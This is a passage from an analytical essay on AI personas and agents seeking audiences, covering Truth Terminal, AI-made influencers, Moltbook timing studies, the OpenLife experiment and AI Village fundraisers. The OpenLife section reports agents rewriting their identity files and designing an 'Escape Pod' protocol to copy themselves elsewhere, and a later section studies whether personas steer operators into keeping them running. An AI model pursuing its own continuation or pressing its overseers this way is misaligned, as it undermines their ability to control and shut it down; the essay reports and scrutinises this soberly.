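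Sceptics explain the episode mainly by the audience's behaviour. One trader quoted by Ettinger objected that the AI had not planned anything or manipulated anyone, and that people had coached it to write silly things and then sent it free coins. Protos argues that traders fooled themselves because the story confirmed what they already hoped or feared about AI. Blockworks observed that the average buyer did not care how much a human was guiding the posts. Months of apparently machine-made lore made the coin stand out among millions of others, and buyers did not need to believe the story if they expected to sell to someone who did.

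Andreessen seems to have found the episode funny. In *How An AI Bot Became a Crypto Millionaire* (2024), a video from his firm a16z, one of the hosts says he is constantly on the verge of laughing as he describes a coin "with no underlying value" that went from nothing to $300 million in four days through a bot's marketing.

These views can be combined. The model wrote in a voice that people wanted to hear more of, which neither Ayrey nor the traders could have produced as easily. Ayrey provided judgement, access and custody, and the traders put in nearly all of the money, for their own reasons.

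### Attacks, a filter and a foundation

The same attention made the persona a target. Ayrey said in Pirate Wires that a hacker in Australia broke into his account, promoted tokens to dump them on buyers, and gambled away the proceeds at online casinos. Other people tried to influence the model directly. It once posted about a token because a user had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave.

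Ayrey responded by adding a filter that reduced the persona's contact with cryptocurrency traders. He gave up quick gains from promotion, which belong to G in the earlier formula for a good name, and protected whatever the character might earn later. Ayrey made this decision himself, although the model's own output had been tending toward promotion.

In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation for the persona. Pirate Wires describes it as a way for the AI to enter into legal contracts with the help of human custodians, and as a step towards some form of legal personhood. Ayrey hoped the persona would one day choose to become an investor and sit on his board. By then the persona was repeatedly offering, in conversation, to give him all of its memecoin money.

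A foundation can separate the persona's assets from Ayrey's personal ones, which protects them if he goes bankrupt or loses interest. The model still doesn't control the assets, because custodians must sign on the foundation's behalf. The custodians may treat the model's output as instructions, but they decide which outputs to follow, much as Ayrey chose among the branches.

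## How much human work keeps a persona going?

Ayrey approved Truth Terminal's posts, held its log-ins and managed its money. Other personas run with less supervision, and some post for days without anyone reading the drafts. Even these depend on people for several things, mostly unrelated to writing.

### What a persona needs from people

| What the persona needs | Who usually supplies it | What happens if that person leaves |
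|---|---|---|
| Log-in and recovery details | The operator, who opened the account with her own email address or phone | Posting stops the next time the platform asks for a log-in |
| Payment for computing | The operator's bank card | The model stops responding when the credit runs out |
| Memory files | Software writes them, and the operator or a platform stores them | The files may survive, but nobody repairs or moves them |
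| A stable style | The model, plus the operator's instructions and corrections | The style drifts and nobody corrects it |
| Choice of what to publish | The operator, or a schedule that she set up | A persona that needs approval falls silent at once, while a scheduled one carries on |
| Replacement of old models | The company that makes the model, and the operator who switches to a new one | The persona fails when the company withdraws its model |
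| A legal owner for the money | The operator, her company or a foundation | Income arrives in an account that nobody else can use |

Suppose Fern, the invented gardening persona, posts on a schedule and its operator suddenly falls ill. For a few weeks readers notice nothing, and commission on seed sales keeps arriving. Then the prepaid computing credit runs out, or the platform sends a security code to the operator's phone, and Fern stops posting. The followers, old posts and memory files still exist. Anyone with the passwords and a bank card could restart Fern in an afternoon, but Fern's earnings can't pay the bill until a person moves the money.

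### Personas run by hand

Yang Mun is an AI-generated monk who comforts viewers in short videos. Columbia News Service's *Millions Found Comfort in a Buddhist Monk. But He Was Never Real* (2026) reports that the character has more than 2.5 million Instagram followers. EBU Spotlight's *Yang Mun* describes a second profile with another million followers, and reports that SynthID, Google's detector for its own AI output, confirmed that the videos were made with Google software.

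According to Columbia News Service, the monk's creator, Shalev Hani, claims to have earned over $300,000 and turned down a $325,000 offer for the persona. The trade site Virtual Humans reports that his sales dashboards showed more than $213,000 in three months, before costs. Hani also sells training at $799 an hour, so he has a reason to advertise how well such personas pay.

The fullest description of an operator's working day comes from a medical student in northern India who calls himself Sam. In January 2026 he created Emily Hart, an AI persona presented as a nurse who supported Donald Trump. Ars Technica's *Indian med student rakes in thousands with AI-generated MAGA hottie* (2026), which opens with the text of WIRED's investigation, describes him as broke after paying for his licensing exams. Sam told WIRED, as quoted by NDTV, that he spent "maybe 30 to 50 minutes" a day on the persona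 and made a few thousand dollars a month. At 40 minutes a day, $3,000 a month would be about $150 an hour. In KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, Sam says four hours a day in an ordinary student job would have earned him about $100 a month.

Google's chatbot Gemini did much of the creative work. It suggested the name and advised Sam to give the character a personality as well as a pretty face. Sam says it also suggested targeting conservatives, though Google disputed his account, according to IBTimes UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI*. Sam tried the same approach with a left-leaning character who had dyed red hair and a nose ring, but it flopped.

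Sam had to keep Emily Hart's appearance stable. The image model drew hair and eyes badly, so he gave her a red cap and sunglasses, even indoors and at night. He also worked out how to get Instagram to promote the videos. He showed a swimsuit picture for a split second, viewers replayed the clip to catch it, and Instagram's ranking system counted the replays as a sign of quality. Videos that would normally have had 200 or 300 views then reached between 10,000 and 50,000.

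Some of the work didn't fit into 50 minutes. The account received 100 to 300 Instagram messages a day, most of which Sam ignored. On Fanvue, a subscription site where he sold explicit AI-generated pictures, an AI feature wrote replies based on earlier chats. Sam still had to see what subscribers sent, which included sexual videos and long messages about bereavement and unhappy marriages. Ej Dickson, who investigated the case for WIRED, told KQED that Sam burnt out very fast.

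Instagram banned the account in February 2026. According to Dickson's summary, quoted by the Daily Dot, the reason was suspected "fraudulent activity", and the character's Facebook page was still up in April. Sam kept the pictures, the prompts and his access to Gemini, but he lost the Instagram followers.

### From approving posts to setting a schedule

Yang Mun and Emily Hart are the least autonomous of these personas. Truth Terminal is more autonomous, because its model wrote freely, though Ayrey chose among the results. Claude's Corner is more autonomous still, since Anthropic's staff publish its essays unedited. The scheduled agents on Moltbook go further, because nobody has to approve their posts. The agents in the OpenLife experiment, described below, could also change their own schedules and instructions.

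A persona can be high on this scale and still depend completely on its operator for log-ins and money. It can also be low on the scale even if AI helped create it. A chatbot designed much of Emily Hart's character but had no part in running the account.

### Using timing to separate agents from people

A reader of Moltbook can't see whether an agent posted on its own schedule or because its operator told it to. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to infer this from timing. OpenClaw agents wake at set intervals, in a cycle called the heartbeat, and Moltbook at that time instructed them to wait at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly, and that human intervention would make its timing less regular.

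The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 6 minutes, 6 minutes, 12 minutes and 15.6 hours also average 4 hours, but give more than 1.5. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced and the rest as mixed.

Li released two versions of the paper five days apart, with quite different results.

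| | 7 February version | 12 February version |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 10 days | 14 days |
| Posts needed to classify an account | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 of 22,020 | 9,838 of 55,932 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Mixed | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li attributes the change to the longer period and to excluding comment timing, which had made some accounts look more regular. Even the later percentages cover only the 17.6% of accounts that posted often enough to classify.

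The first version had other evidence for the timing measure. Li found that 18.3% of the most regular agents and 28.5% of the most irregular ones had owners with no followers on X, a possible sign of throwaway accounts. Irregular agents also scored higher for promotional and similar content. Both patterns disappeared in the larger dataset. Li now argues that timing, content and ownership reflect separate aspects of human involvement. That may be true, but it means content and ownership no longer support the timing measure.

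### A platform outage as a test

The main remaining support for the method comes from an outage. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after researchers at the security firm Wiz found its database open to anyone. Before reopening on 3 February, the platform reset every agent's access token, the credential its software uses to log in. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after reopening, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were prompting those accounts, while scheduled agents stayed offline until their operators noticed the outage.

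Elsewhere the paper gives the opposite explanation. It reports that 47.9% of active accounts looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February, and says this was because heartbeat agents resumed without manual work before human operators came back. If Moltbook reset every token, no agent could have resumed without manual work.

The outage may also have distorted the measure it is supposed to validate. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for two days before the outage and two days after it, the 44-hour gap Li reports would raise its coefficient to about 1.4, enough to class it as human-influenced. (The shutdown and restart times Li lists are nearly 68 hours apart, which would make the effect larger.) Li's methods section mentions removing gaps of less than a second, but not the outage gap.

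The number of agents each person had to reconnect is uncertain. Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of activity on Moltbook, links 2,328 agents to the X handle of the platform's founder and at most four to any other handle. The two counts probably cover different agents, since anyone could register thousands with a simple script and never use them.

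### Where the viral posts came from

Li traced six themes that made Moltbook famous to the first post or comment containing certain keywords, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Accounts with irregular timing were the first to post about machine consciousness, cryptocurrency and Crustafarianism, a mock religion about crustaceans. An account in the mixed class, with a coefficient of 0.88, wrote the first anti-human post. The phrase "my human" was in the platform's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Li could not determine where claims about a secret language came from.

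In the later version, Li also counts the anti-human theme as probably human in origin, because its share of posts fell from 0.43% before the outage to 0.06% after it. The other five themes also became rarer, by factors of 1.5 to 4. Li infers that people had been keeping most of them going, but online jokes often fade within a week anyway.

Only four of the accounts that started a theme could be given a timing class. If 15.3% of accounts were autonomous, a random draw of four would include no autonomous accounts about half the time. Searching for words such as "existence" also finds the first mention of a topic, which may not be the post that people shared. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, provides better evidence. Li reports that Stewart traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts, or to posts that did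 not exist on Moltbook.

### What timing cannot show

Regular timing shows that software did the posting, but a person may still have decided what to post. Four Moltbook accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments that Li collected in the first ten days, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script, but adds in the later version that their comments were more varied than this would suggest.

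Irregular timing is even weaker evidence of human involvement. *Autoreflection* (2026), a direct reply to Li, accepts that a steady heartbeat indicates automation but lists reasons an automated agent might post irregularly. It may respond to a mention, retry after hitting a usage limit, wake up without posting, or stop because its user's laptop has shut down.

The last of these can change an agent's class by itself. If an agent posts at random on a fraction p of its wakings, its coefficient of variation is √(1−p). It must post on more than three-quarters of its wakings to score below 0.5. An agent that posts on a quarter of them scores 0.87, which puts it in the mixed class. Li's autonomous accounts also posted a median of 11.3 times a day, whereas a four-hour heartbeat with one post per waking allows only six, so many of them probably ran on some other schedule.

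Human upkeep can change when an agent posts without affecting what it writes. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports on Moltbook agents that were scheduled to run every 20 minutes and restarted by hand when a session failed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their study. Because the median gap between these agents' actions was under four minutes, they called the pattern a clear sign of automation, the opposite of Li's conclusion.

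*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) adds checks for human sleep. One flags an agent as possibly human-controlled if fewer than 10% of its posts appear between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern time. An operator in India, like Sam, could pass this check by working office hours, because those hours are daytime there. A second check, for silences of more than 12 hours, might catch him.

In Li's data, 474 of the 629 accounts that looked autonomous in the first period posted nothing in the days that followed. Li suggests that many were experiments that their operators abandoned. Some operators may never have reconnected their agents after the outage.

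### OpenLife

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to build agents that would keep themselves going. They ran six agents on a modified version of OpenClaw for about twelve weeks from March 2026 and assigned them no tasks. All six posted publicly on X. The agents also made music, essays and websites.

The researchers created the accounts, repaired failures and made technical changes, often at the agents' request. They gave each agent $600 to pay for its model and treated running out of money as death. No agent earned enough to survive, so from 9 May the researchers paid each a "basic income" of $15 a day. The agents' first earnings came in June, when a stranger paid $5, equal to eight hours of basic income, for a book of essays that an agent called sami had compiled and put on sale.

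The agents did more to maintain their own continuity than a typical persona does. Software stored their memories as a network of linked statements, and the agents rewrote the files that described who they were and how they should act. Early on, sami woke every five minutes through the night and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami chose its name and rewrote its identity file as a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

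The agents also tried to verify one another's continuity, especially to tell an autonomous agent from a person pasting in a model's output. sami proposed a three-part proof of life, which the others adopted. An agent should have a credential from passing an authentication gateway by itself, a continuous record of running on its own budget, and signatures from established agents that recognise it. Agents provide these signatures by signing a hash (a short code that changes if the data changes) of each other's memory. The "Escape Pod" protocol requires the group to agree that an agent's host machine has failed before an encrypted copy of the agent may move elsewhere.

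A signed hash can show that a memory file has not changed since another agent signed it, but not that the file was free of human edits before then. None of the six could strictly pass the budget test either, because the researchers supplied their money. The signatures would also be weak evidence to an outsider, since the same few people could reset or halt every agent that signed. Masumori and colleagues describe the scheme's design but report no trial against an impostor.

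Their evidence about behaviour is more solid. They counted a chat message as spontaneous if an agent sent it when nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. Across about 10,500 messages, the share of spontaneous ones grew until they dominated. The agents also became easier to tell apart by the content of the text they produced alone, but they stayed almost indistinguishable in chat. The differences were in what each agent wrote about, so they don't establish that the agents had stable personalities.

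The cause of the spontaneous activity is less clear. In late April Masumori and colleagues deleted a default instruction that told agents to have no independent goals and not to pursue self-preservation, and replaced the description "personal assistant" with "artificial life, living in the real world". Spontaneous messages rose steeply afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate emergent behaviour from the effect of this change, and that the agents could also learn about the purpose of the experiment.

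### Does the persona steer its operator?

These cases can be read as an operator running a business with AI as a tool. Hani's refusal to sell Yang Mun fits this reading. If his figures are right, the persona brought in about $71,000 a month before costs. Ignoring those costs, the earlier formula for a good name implies that turning down $325,000 makes sense if his δ, the value today of a dollar next month, is above about 0.82. Keeping the account could therefore be the better choice even if the risk of losing it were as high as about 18% a month. Sam's burnout fits too, since the persona was still popular when he came to dislike the work.

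On the other reading, the persona steers an operator who has reasons to keep it going. Ayrey said that Truth Terminal had persuaded him to act on its behalf. Anthropic started the newsletter Claude's Corner in response to Claude Opus 3's retirement interview. The OpenLife researchers adopted changes that their agents proposed, and paid them an allowance when they would otherwise have "died". But Anthropic gets publicity from the newsletter, and the researchers needed the agents running to continue their study, so both might have done the same without being asked by a model.

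Emily Hart's audience seems to have influenced Sam more than the character did. She began as a fairly generic nurse, and the first few messages he received came from Trump supporters in their sixties and seventies. He then made her more political, and the most divisive captions got the most attention. Gemini, which he used as an adviser, may have encouraged this, but nothing suggests that it was trying to keep Emily Hart going.

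An experiment could distinguish between the two readings. Researchers could recruit operators who are thinking of closing their personas, and randomly assign half of the personas to generate private appeals to be kept running. If the operators are only managing a tool, the appeals should make no difference when income and costs are equal. If operators who receive appeals keep paying for longer than the others, the model's output affects its own upkeep. A sad letter written in advance could have the same effect, so evidence of steering would also require the model to adapt its appeals, dropping arguments that don't move the operator and developing those that do.

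The choice of model offers a simpler test. An operator who only wants the income should switch to a cheaper model if followers like it just as much. One who keeps paying for the old model is attached to something other than the income, though the model may have done nothing to cause that attachment.

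## Can AI agents build an audience by themselves?

Truth Terminal and Emily Hart each had a person working out what readers would enjoy. Researchers tested bots without that help long before language models could write well, and some of the bots still became popular.

### Bots before language models

In 2010 researchers in Turin were copying data from aNobii, a social network for book lovers whose members were mostly Italian. Their program needed an account to see some pages, so they gave it an empty one named lajello, with no picture or books. That July the site began recording every profile visit in a private guestbook that the profile's owner could read. The program opened every profile it could reach about twice a month, so tens of thousands of members could now see that an unfamiliar account kept visiting their profiles.

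*People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (Aiello, Deplano and colleagues, 2014) reports that 1,263 people had written 2,435 public messages to the bot lajello by the end of the experiment, many of them believing it was a person. In December 2011, only a well-known writer had received messages from more people. Some members copied the bot by setting up empty profiles of their own, and others began writing to those too.

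This popularity did not last on its own. Each round of visits set off a burst of messages that soon died down, and the messages nearly stopped when the researchers paused the program from February to September 2011.

Aiello and colleagues then tested whether lajello could influence people. On the night of 8 November 2011, the program posted about 3,000 messages, each recommending that someone add a particular member as a contact. Of the 361 people who added any contact in the next 36 hours, about 188 followed the recommendation. The researchers report this as a 52% success rate, but only about one in sixteen of all the recommendations worked. When an algorithm matched the recommendation to the recipient, people who had already written to lajello accepted far more often than people who had not. They may have trusted a familiar name, or people who write to strangers may be more willing to add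 them. Members founded a group called "Hands off lajello", which grew to 102 people, but administrators suspended the account soon after the test.

*Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with 120 bots that had names, photographs and short biographies. Each bot became active at random intervals during the day, posted or reposted one tweet, and followed between one and five people from a list of 200. In 30 days the bots received 4,999 follows from 1,952 users, an average of about 42 per bot, and Twitter suspended 38 of them. More than a fifth of the bots passed 100 followers. On Klout, a commercial influence score that ran from 1 to 100, the highest-scoring bot reached 42, compared with 27 for Fabricio Benevenuto, one of the researchers who ran the experiment.

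How often a bot woke mattered most for its follower count. Half the bots woke every half-hour on average and the rest every hour, and this difference accounted for 49% to 73% of the variation in followers, depending on which group of people the bots targeted. But a bot that wakes twice as often also follows about twice as many people, some of whom will follow back out of courtesy. The experiment can't separate these followers from those interested in the posts.

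Half the bots only copied other people's tweets. The others also wrote tweets with a Markov generator, which picks each word according to how often it followed the previous two in a sample of tweets. The results were often terrible, such as "Why isn't go in the morning! night y'all". The bots that used the generator still gained slightly more followers than the copiers, and many more replies and shares. However, the comparison covers only accounts that were still active at the end of the month, and Twitter was more likely to suspend the bots that used the generator.

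Bots gained the most followers when they followed software developers with no particular connection to one another. They gained the fewest when they followed a tight-knit group of developers, presumably because a newcomer stands out among people who all know each other.

In both experiments the software approached people first, and it did not disclose what it was.

### Two fundraisers, a year apart

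The closest thing to a repeated trial with language models comes from the AI Village, run by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI. AI Digest gives each agent a computer, gives the team a group chat and a shared goal, and streams their work to the public. For the first goal, in April 2025, it asked the agents to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. It set the same goal again in April 2026.

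In 2025 visitors could talk to the agents in the group chat. According to Tekofsky, in *Season 1 Recap*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was clearly the best performer. It set up the donation page, opened an account on X (formerly Twitter), held a question session and sent out a press release. Its most successful posts, in AI Digest's summary, were a series about mosquito executives panicking over malaria donations. (A Claude model wrote that summary, which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes.)

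The agent running on OpenAI's o1 was assigned to Reddit. It tried to earn karma by commenting so that it could later post in communities that might care about the fundraiser, but Reddit suspended it as a bot first. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, o1 was paying a newcomer's dues. Because the karma was mainly for later use, this was also small-scale reputation farming, though for a good cause. By the last day of the fundraiser, both of the team's X accounts were also suspended or inaccessible.

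The 2026 team had newer models and no visitors in its chat. It chose Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) as its charity and produced much more material. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) lists a 29-page campaign site, two videos, two games and a collaborative poem.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
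| Later replacements or additions | o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 |
| Duration | 38 days, about 60 hours of running time | 23 days, 93 "agent hours" |
| Visitors in the chat | Yes | No |
| Followers on X | Hundreds, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Barely 10, for GPT-5.4 |
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510, from 17 donors |

The 93-hour figure may be too high. It works out to about four hours for every calendar day, but the agents run only on weekdays, which would give about 68 hours. Either way, the second team had at least as much time as the first and raised about a quarter as much.

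In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) blames the fall in donations mainly on a loss of human interest. People watching the agents had been the main source of donations in 2025. With the chat closed, viewers could not join in or help. Many people were also using agents at work by 2026, which made a fundraiser run by AI less novel.

The agents also spent most of their effort promoting the campaign to other AIs. They had just spent a week on platforms built for agents, and they continued to use them. On ClawPrint, a blogging site for agents that had 37 writers, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

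All of these explanations are plausible, but two runs can't show how much each one contributed because several things changed at once. A Claude model ran the successful X account in 2025, and a GPT model ran the unsuccessful one in 2026. Tekofsky notes that GPT models did badly on social media in both years, so the choice of model might explain the 2026 account's lack of followers even if the public's mood hadn't changed. The 2026 agents also needed approval for unsolicited outreach, and a technical fault lost their first requests. For the first twelve days, they believed that the 2025 team had raised only $232 and celebrated beating that total.

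Chance could also explain some of the difference. The 17 donors in 2026 gave an average of $30, and three more gifts of $500 would have closed the gap. To separate the causes, the organisers would need to run several teams with the same models in the same month and let visitors into the chats of a randomly chosen half. This still wouldn't test the effect of novelty, because the first AI fundraiser can't be repeated.

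The comparison counts against the prediction that more capable agents would automatically attract more people. Tekofsky considers the 2026 agents' work more impressive than the previous year's. The agents still depended on outsiders for some of their best ideas. GPT-5.4 assumed it couldn't open a YouTube channel until a supporter called Minuteandone told it that it could. Minuteandone also reported broken links, suggested making a game, and objected that an automatic thank-you letter misled donors about who had written it.

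### Later attempts to win readers

The agents in the AI Village have had several other goals that needed an audience. After the first fundraiser, they set themselves the goal of writing a story and sharing it with 100 people in person. The event they organised brought 23 people to a park, according to AI Digest's *Village blog*.

In November 2025, the agents' goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. AI Digest reports that in the first 11 days they sent more than 120 marketing emails but spent most of their time fixing faults in the game. Their next goal was to start blogs on Substack, a newsletter platform. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) reports that the agents published thoughtful posts on AI consciousness and had real exchanges with human readers. They then lost nine days to a technical fault before finding that the same files looked different to each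 of them.

In May 2026, the agents moved on to running YouTube channels. On the first day they uploaded so many videos that Tekofsky stopped them and said this was the opposite of what the goal was about. AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026) describes how the agents responded by reviewing one another's work. GPT-5.5 had such strict standards that it published nothing all week.

When the agents in these runs could choose what to do next, they mostly chose work with quick results. An agent can see immediately whether a file has uploaded or a bug is gone, but readers respond slowly and often not at all. The agents' choices suggest a practical weakness that has little to do with how well they write.

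### Agents with an audience of agents

On Moltbook, an agent doesn't have to hide that it is an AI or find people who are interested in one. The platform even reverses the usual test for bots by making the agent solve a disguised arithmetic problem, meant to be easy for a language model, before a post becomes visible.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, the Columbia University study mentioned earlier whose sessions were restarted by hand, looked at how settings affect the way agents behave there. For a week in 2026, the researchers ran 13 agents for about 400 sessions each. One agent had default settings, four had different personality files, four used different models, and four had different rules on autonomy and memory.

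The personality file had the largest effect on how the agents wrote. An agent called Explainer, with instructions to unpack every idea fully, averaged 261 words per post or comment. Oracle, with instructions to speak rarely, averaged nine. Across different models, the average ranged from 96 to 216 words. Memory had a less obvious effect. With cautious rules and no memory, an agent took part in 11 of Moltbook's communities. With the same rules and a full memory, it took part in four. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* suggests that an agent with no memory can't form a habit of returning to the same place, but this is only a guess because there was just one agent in each condition.

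These results don't show which settings win attention, because the study measured what the agents wrote and where they wrote it, but not the karma or followers they received. The paper also calls one week too short for a reputation to form. An operator can evidently give an agent a distinctive voice with a page of text, but the experiment doesn't show whether anyone prefers that voice.

The study's instructions to its agents raise doubts about the value of attention on Moltbook. In each session, all 13 agents had to upvote every post they found interesting and follow any agent whose posts they had upvoted several times, so the followers gained this way resulted partly from the instructions. If many operators give similar instructions, follower counts measure which posts reach agents that have been told to follow others.

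Shin (2026) built AI-Gram, a picture-sharing network with 1,007 AI agents. People can like pictures but cannot post, comment or follow. Every 10 to 45 minutes, each agent looks at recent posts and decides whether to publish a picture, react to another agent's, follow an account or wait. The site has no ranking algorithm. Each agent sees posts from the accounts it follows plus up to ten chosen at random.

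Attention was still uneven. Some posts started chains in which agents answered one picture with another, and the longest chain reached 60 pictures. Posts with a chain received an average of 13.0 reactions, compared with 1.7 for the rest. Shin calls this ratio an upper limit because the replies in a chain count as reactions. A good picture may also attract both a chain and likes, so the chain may not have caused the other reactions.

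Shin also tried to predict which agents would form ties. Agents with similar pictures or captions were more likely to be linked, but this difference almost disappeared once the model included how many links each agent already had and how many neighbours the two shared. On this evidence, an agent's place in the network mattered more than its style. The result is partly circular, since an agent with many links is by definition more likely to be linked to any other agent. It is still consistent with agents mostly meeting through accounts they already follow, and with gaining followers early helping an agent more than originality does.

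### How unequal is the attention?

Researchers have measured inequality in posting on Moltbook more precisely than inequality in karma or followers. They usually use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same amount and 1 if one account has everything. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports 0.839 for activity. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports 0.84, compared with 0.47 for similar communities on Reddit. The busiest agent in that study wrote 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks, nearly twenty times as many as the busiest Reddit user. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), one account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about 426 a day, but the study did not check that every account was an AI.

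*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* reports that followers are distributed according to a power law, with a few accounts having an enormous number and most having very few. Judging by Zerhoudi and colleagues' figures, karma is at least as unevenly distributed.

On Moltbook, the number of posts an agent writes is only weakly correlated with its number of followers (0.25), accounting for about 6% of the variation. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* concludes that agents have learned to filter out noise, but there is a more mundane explanation. In Freitas and colleagues' experiment, greater activity meant contacting more people, whereas an agent on Moltbook can write hundreds of posts without contacting another account. Posts also compete for limited space in the feed, and accounts don't follow agents they have never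 seen.

Popularity can become more unequal just because it is visible. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeated a well-known experiment in which people chose among 48 songs, but used populations of 13 different language models instead of people. When the models chose independently, the average Gini coefficient for the songs' popularity was 0.446. When they had information about earlier choices, it rose to 0.706 under weak social influence and 0.794 under strong. Inequality rose in all 13 models under strong influence.

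Moltbook also displays scores and follower counts, and many agents there run on similar models. If they respond to popularity in the same way, some of the leading accounts could owe their position to a few early votes, and their standing would be a poor measure of how good their posts are. The comparison with songs may not fully hold, though, because an agent gives up nothing by choosing a persona.

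### Can an agent use this standing elsewhere?

Suppose Fern, the invented gardening persona, has 5,000 followers on Moltbook, all of them agents. They can give Fern more karma and make its posts more visible to other agents, but they have no gardens, so Fern's operator earns commission only if one of them passes on a recommendation to an owner who then buys seeds. Agents that shop for their owners might one day do this routinely.

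The 2026 fundraiser is the closest thing to a test, and its result was poor. Agents that had written enormous amounts on agent platforms raised $510, and according to AI Digest's summary, donations depended heavily on individual people coming across the campaign. One donor, a GitHub user called AliKelDev, had verified Gemini's Moltbook account with a post on X. That connection existed because Moltbook requires a human sponsor, so it is weak evidence that an audience of agents brings in money.

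A few projects are trying to let agents carry their reputation from one site to another. The AI Agent Business and Social Network, for example, keeps a registry of verifiable agent identities that other systems can consult when deciding which agents to trust. A registry can show that the same agent is active on two sites, but that doesn't give the second site a reason to value karma that came mostly from bots following their instructions.

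### What holds agents back?

Writing ability was not the main obstacle for the early bots. An empty profile became one of the best-known accounts on aNobii, and bots that posted half-random text gained followers on Twitter. Better writing may help once people are already looking, as the mosquito jokes did. Writing now also affects whether an agent can get onto a site, because moderators can recognise a model's style even when the text is fluent. In 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to post on Hacker News and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with programmers and AI researchers, but its writing did not look human.

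Platforms can cut off an agent's access at any time, as they did with lajello, a third of the Twitter bots and o1. This explains why some of these audiences didn't last, but not why GPT-5.4 had barely ten followers on a working X account. The Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in doing good effectively, hosts labelled bots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (bot) used it to present the campaign as "an interesting experiment in AI coordination", and Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) thanked readers for their support when the campaign had raised $65 from two donors.

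Human curiosity fits more of the evidence. People wrote to lajello because they wanted to know who was visiting them. Visitors to the AI Village in 2025 wanted to see what the agents would do, and some gave money. Curiosity also fades, which would explain why messages to lajello stopped between visits and why donations were harder to attract in a second fundraiser, although that fundraiser had other problems.

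A persona can build a small audience without endorsement from anyone famous, as lajello did, but endorsement may matter more for a large one. Most of Truth Terminal's growth came after Andreessen paid attention to it. However, nobody has tested the effect of endorsement experimentally, and famous people tend to pick things that are already becoming interesting.

The agents in the AI Village did not start from nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who proposed the project, announced in *My pitch for the AI Village* that he had given it $100,000, about fifty times what the agents raised for charity in 2025. The organisers reported a mailing list of about 15,000 people in a 2025 Manifund funding appeal, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*. Their X account grew from about 800 followers to 3,800 in the two and a half months to 5 June 2025, which included the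 first fundraiser. Some of the new followers came for an unrelated article on AI progress, but the organisers still probably gained more followers from the project than any of the agents did.

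## Do people trust a persona they know to be an AI?

People can enjoy an account without believing anything it posts. Researchers often use "trust" or "engagement" for four different outcomes: following an account, liking the character, believing what it posts and acting on its advice.

Readers of Fern, the invented gardening persona, could show any of these without the others. One reader might have no garden and follow Fern for the slug jokes. Another might be fond of Fern but check every planting date in a book. A third might find Fern's cheerfulness irritating but rely on the dates because they have been right for two years. The platform counts each as one follower, but Fern's operator earns a commission only from readers who act on a recommendation.

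Knowing that Fern is an AI should affect these outcomes differently. Its slug jokes are still as funny, and anyone can still check its planting dates. But if Fern posts that its trowel has lasted ten years, readers who know it is an AI have no reason to believe the claim. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* notes that AI influencers can't use the products they promote but can still make consumers feel they are hearing from someone they know. The study it describes, by Zheran Liu, Juan Mundel and Patricia Huddleston, treats these characters as both social actors and technological systems. Readers who like Fern are responding to it as a social actor, but when they rely on its planting dates, they are treating it more like a good weather app.

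In many marketing studies of virtual influencers, participants look at an invented account for a few minutes and then say how likely they would be to follow it or buy something. They risk nothing by answering, and people often don't do what they say they will in a survey, so records of what people actually did are better evidence.

### When a follower gets an answer

Most of a persona's ties to its followers are parasocial, a term Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced in 1956 for one-sided attachments to public figures. A fan of a television presenter, for example, may feel that she knows him well although he has never heard of her.

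A reply makes a follower's relationship with a persona look less one-sided. A human celebrity can reply to only a few followers, but a language model can reply to every one.

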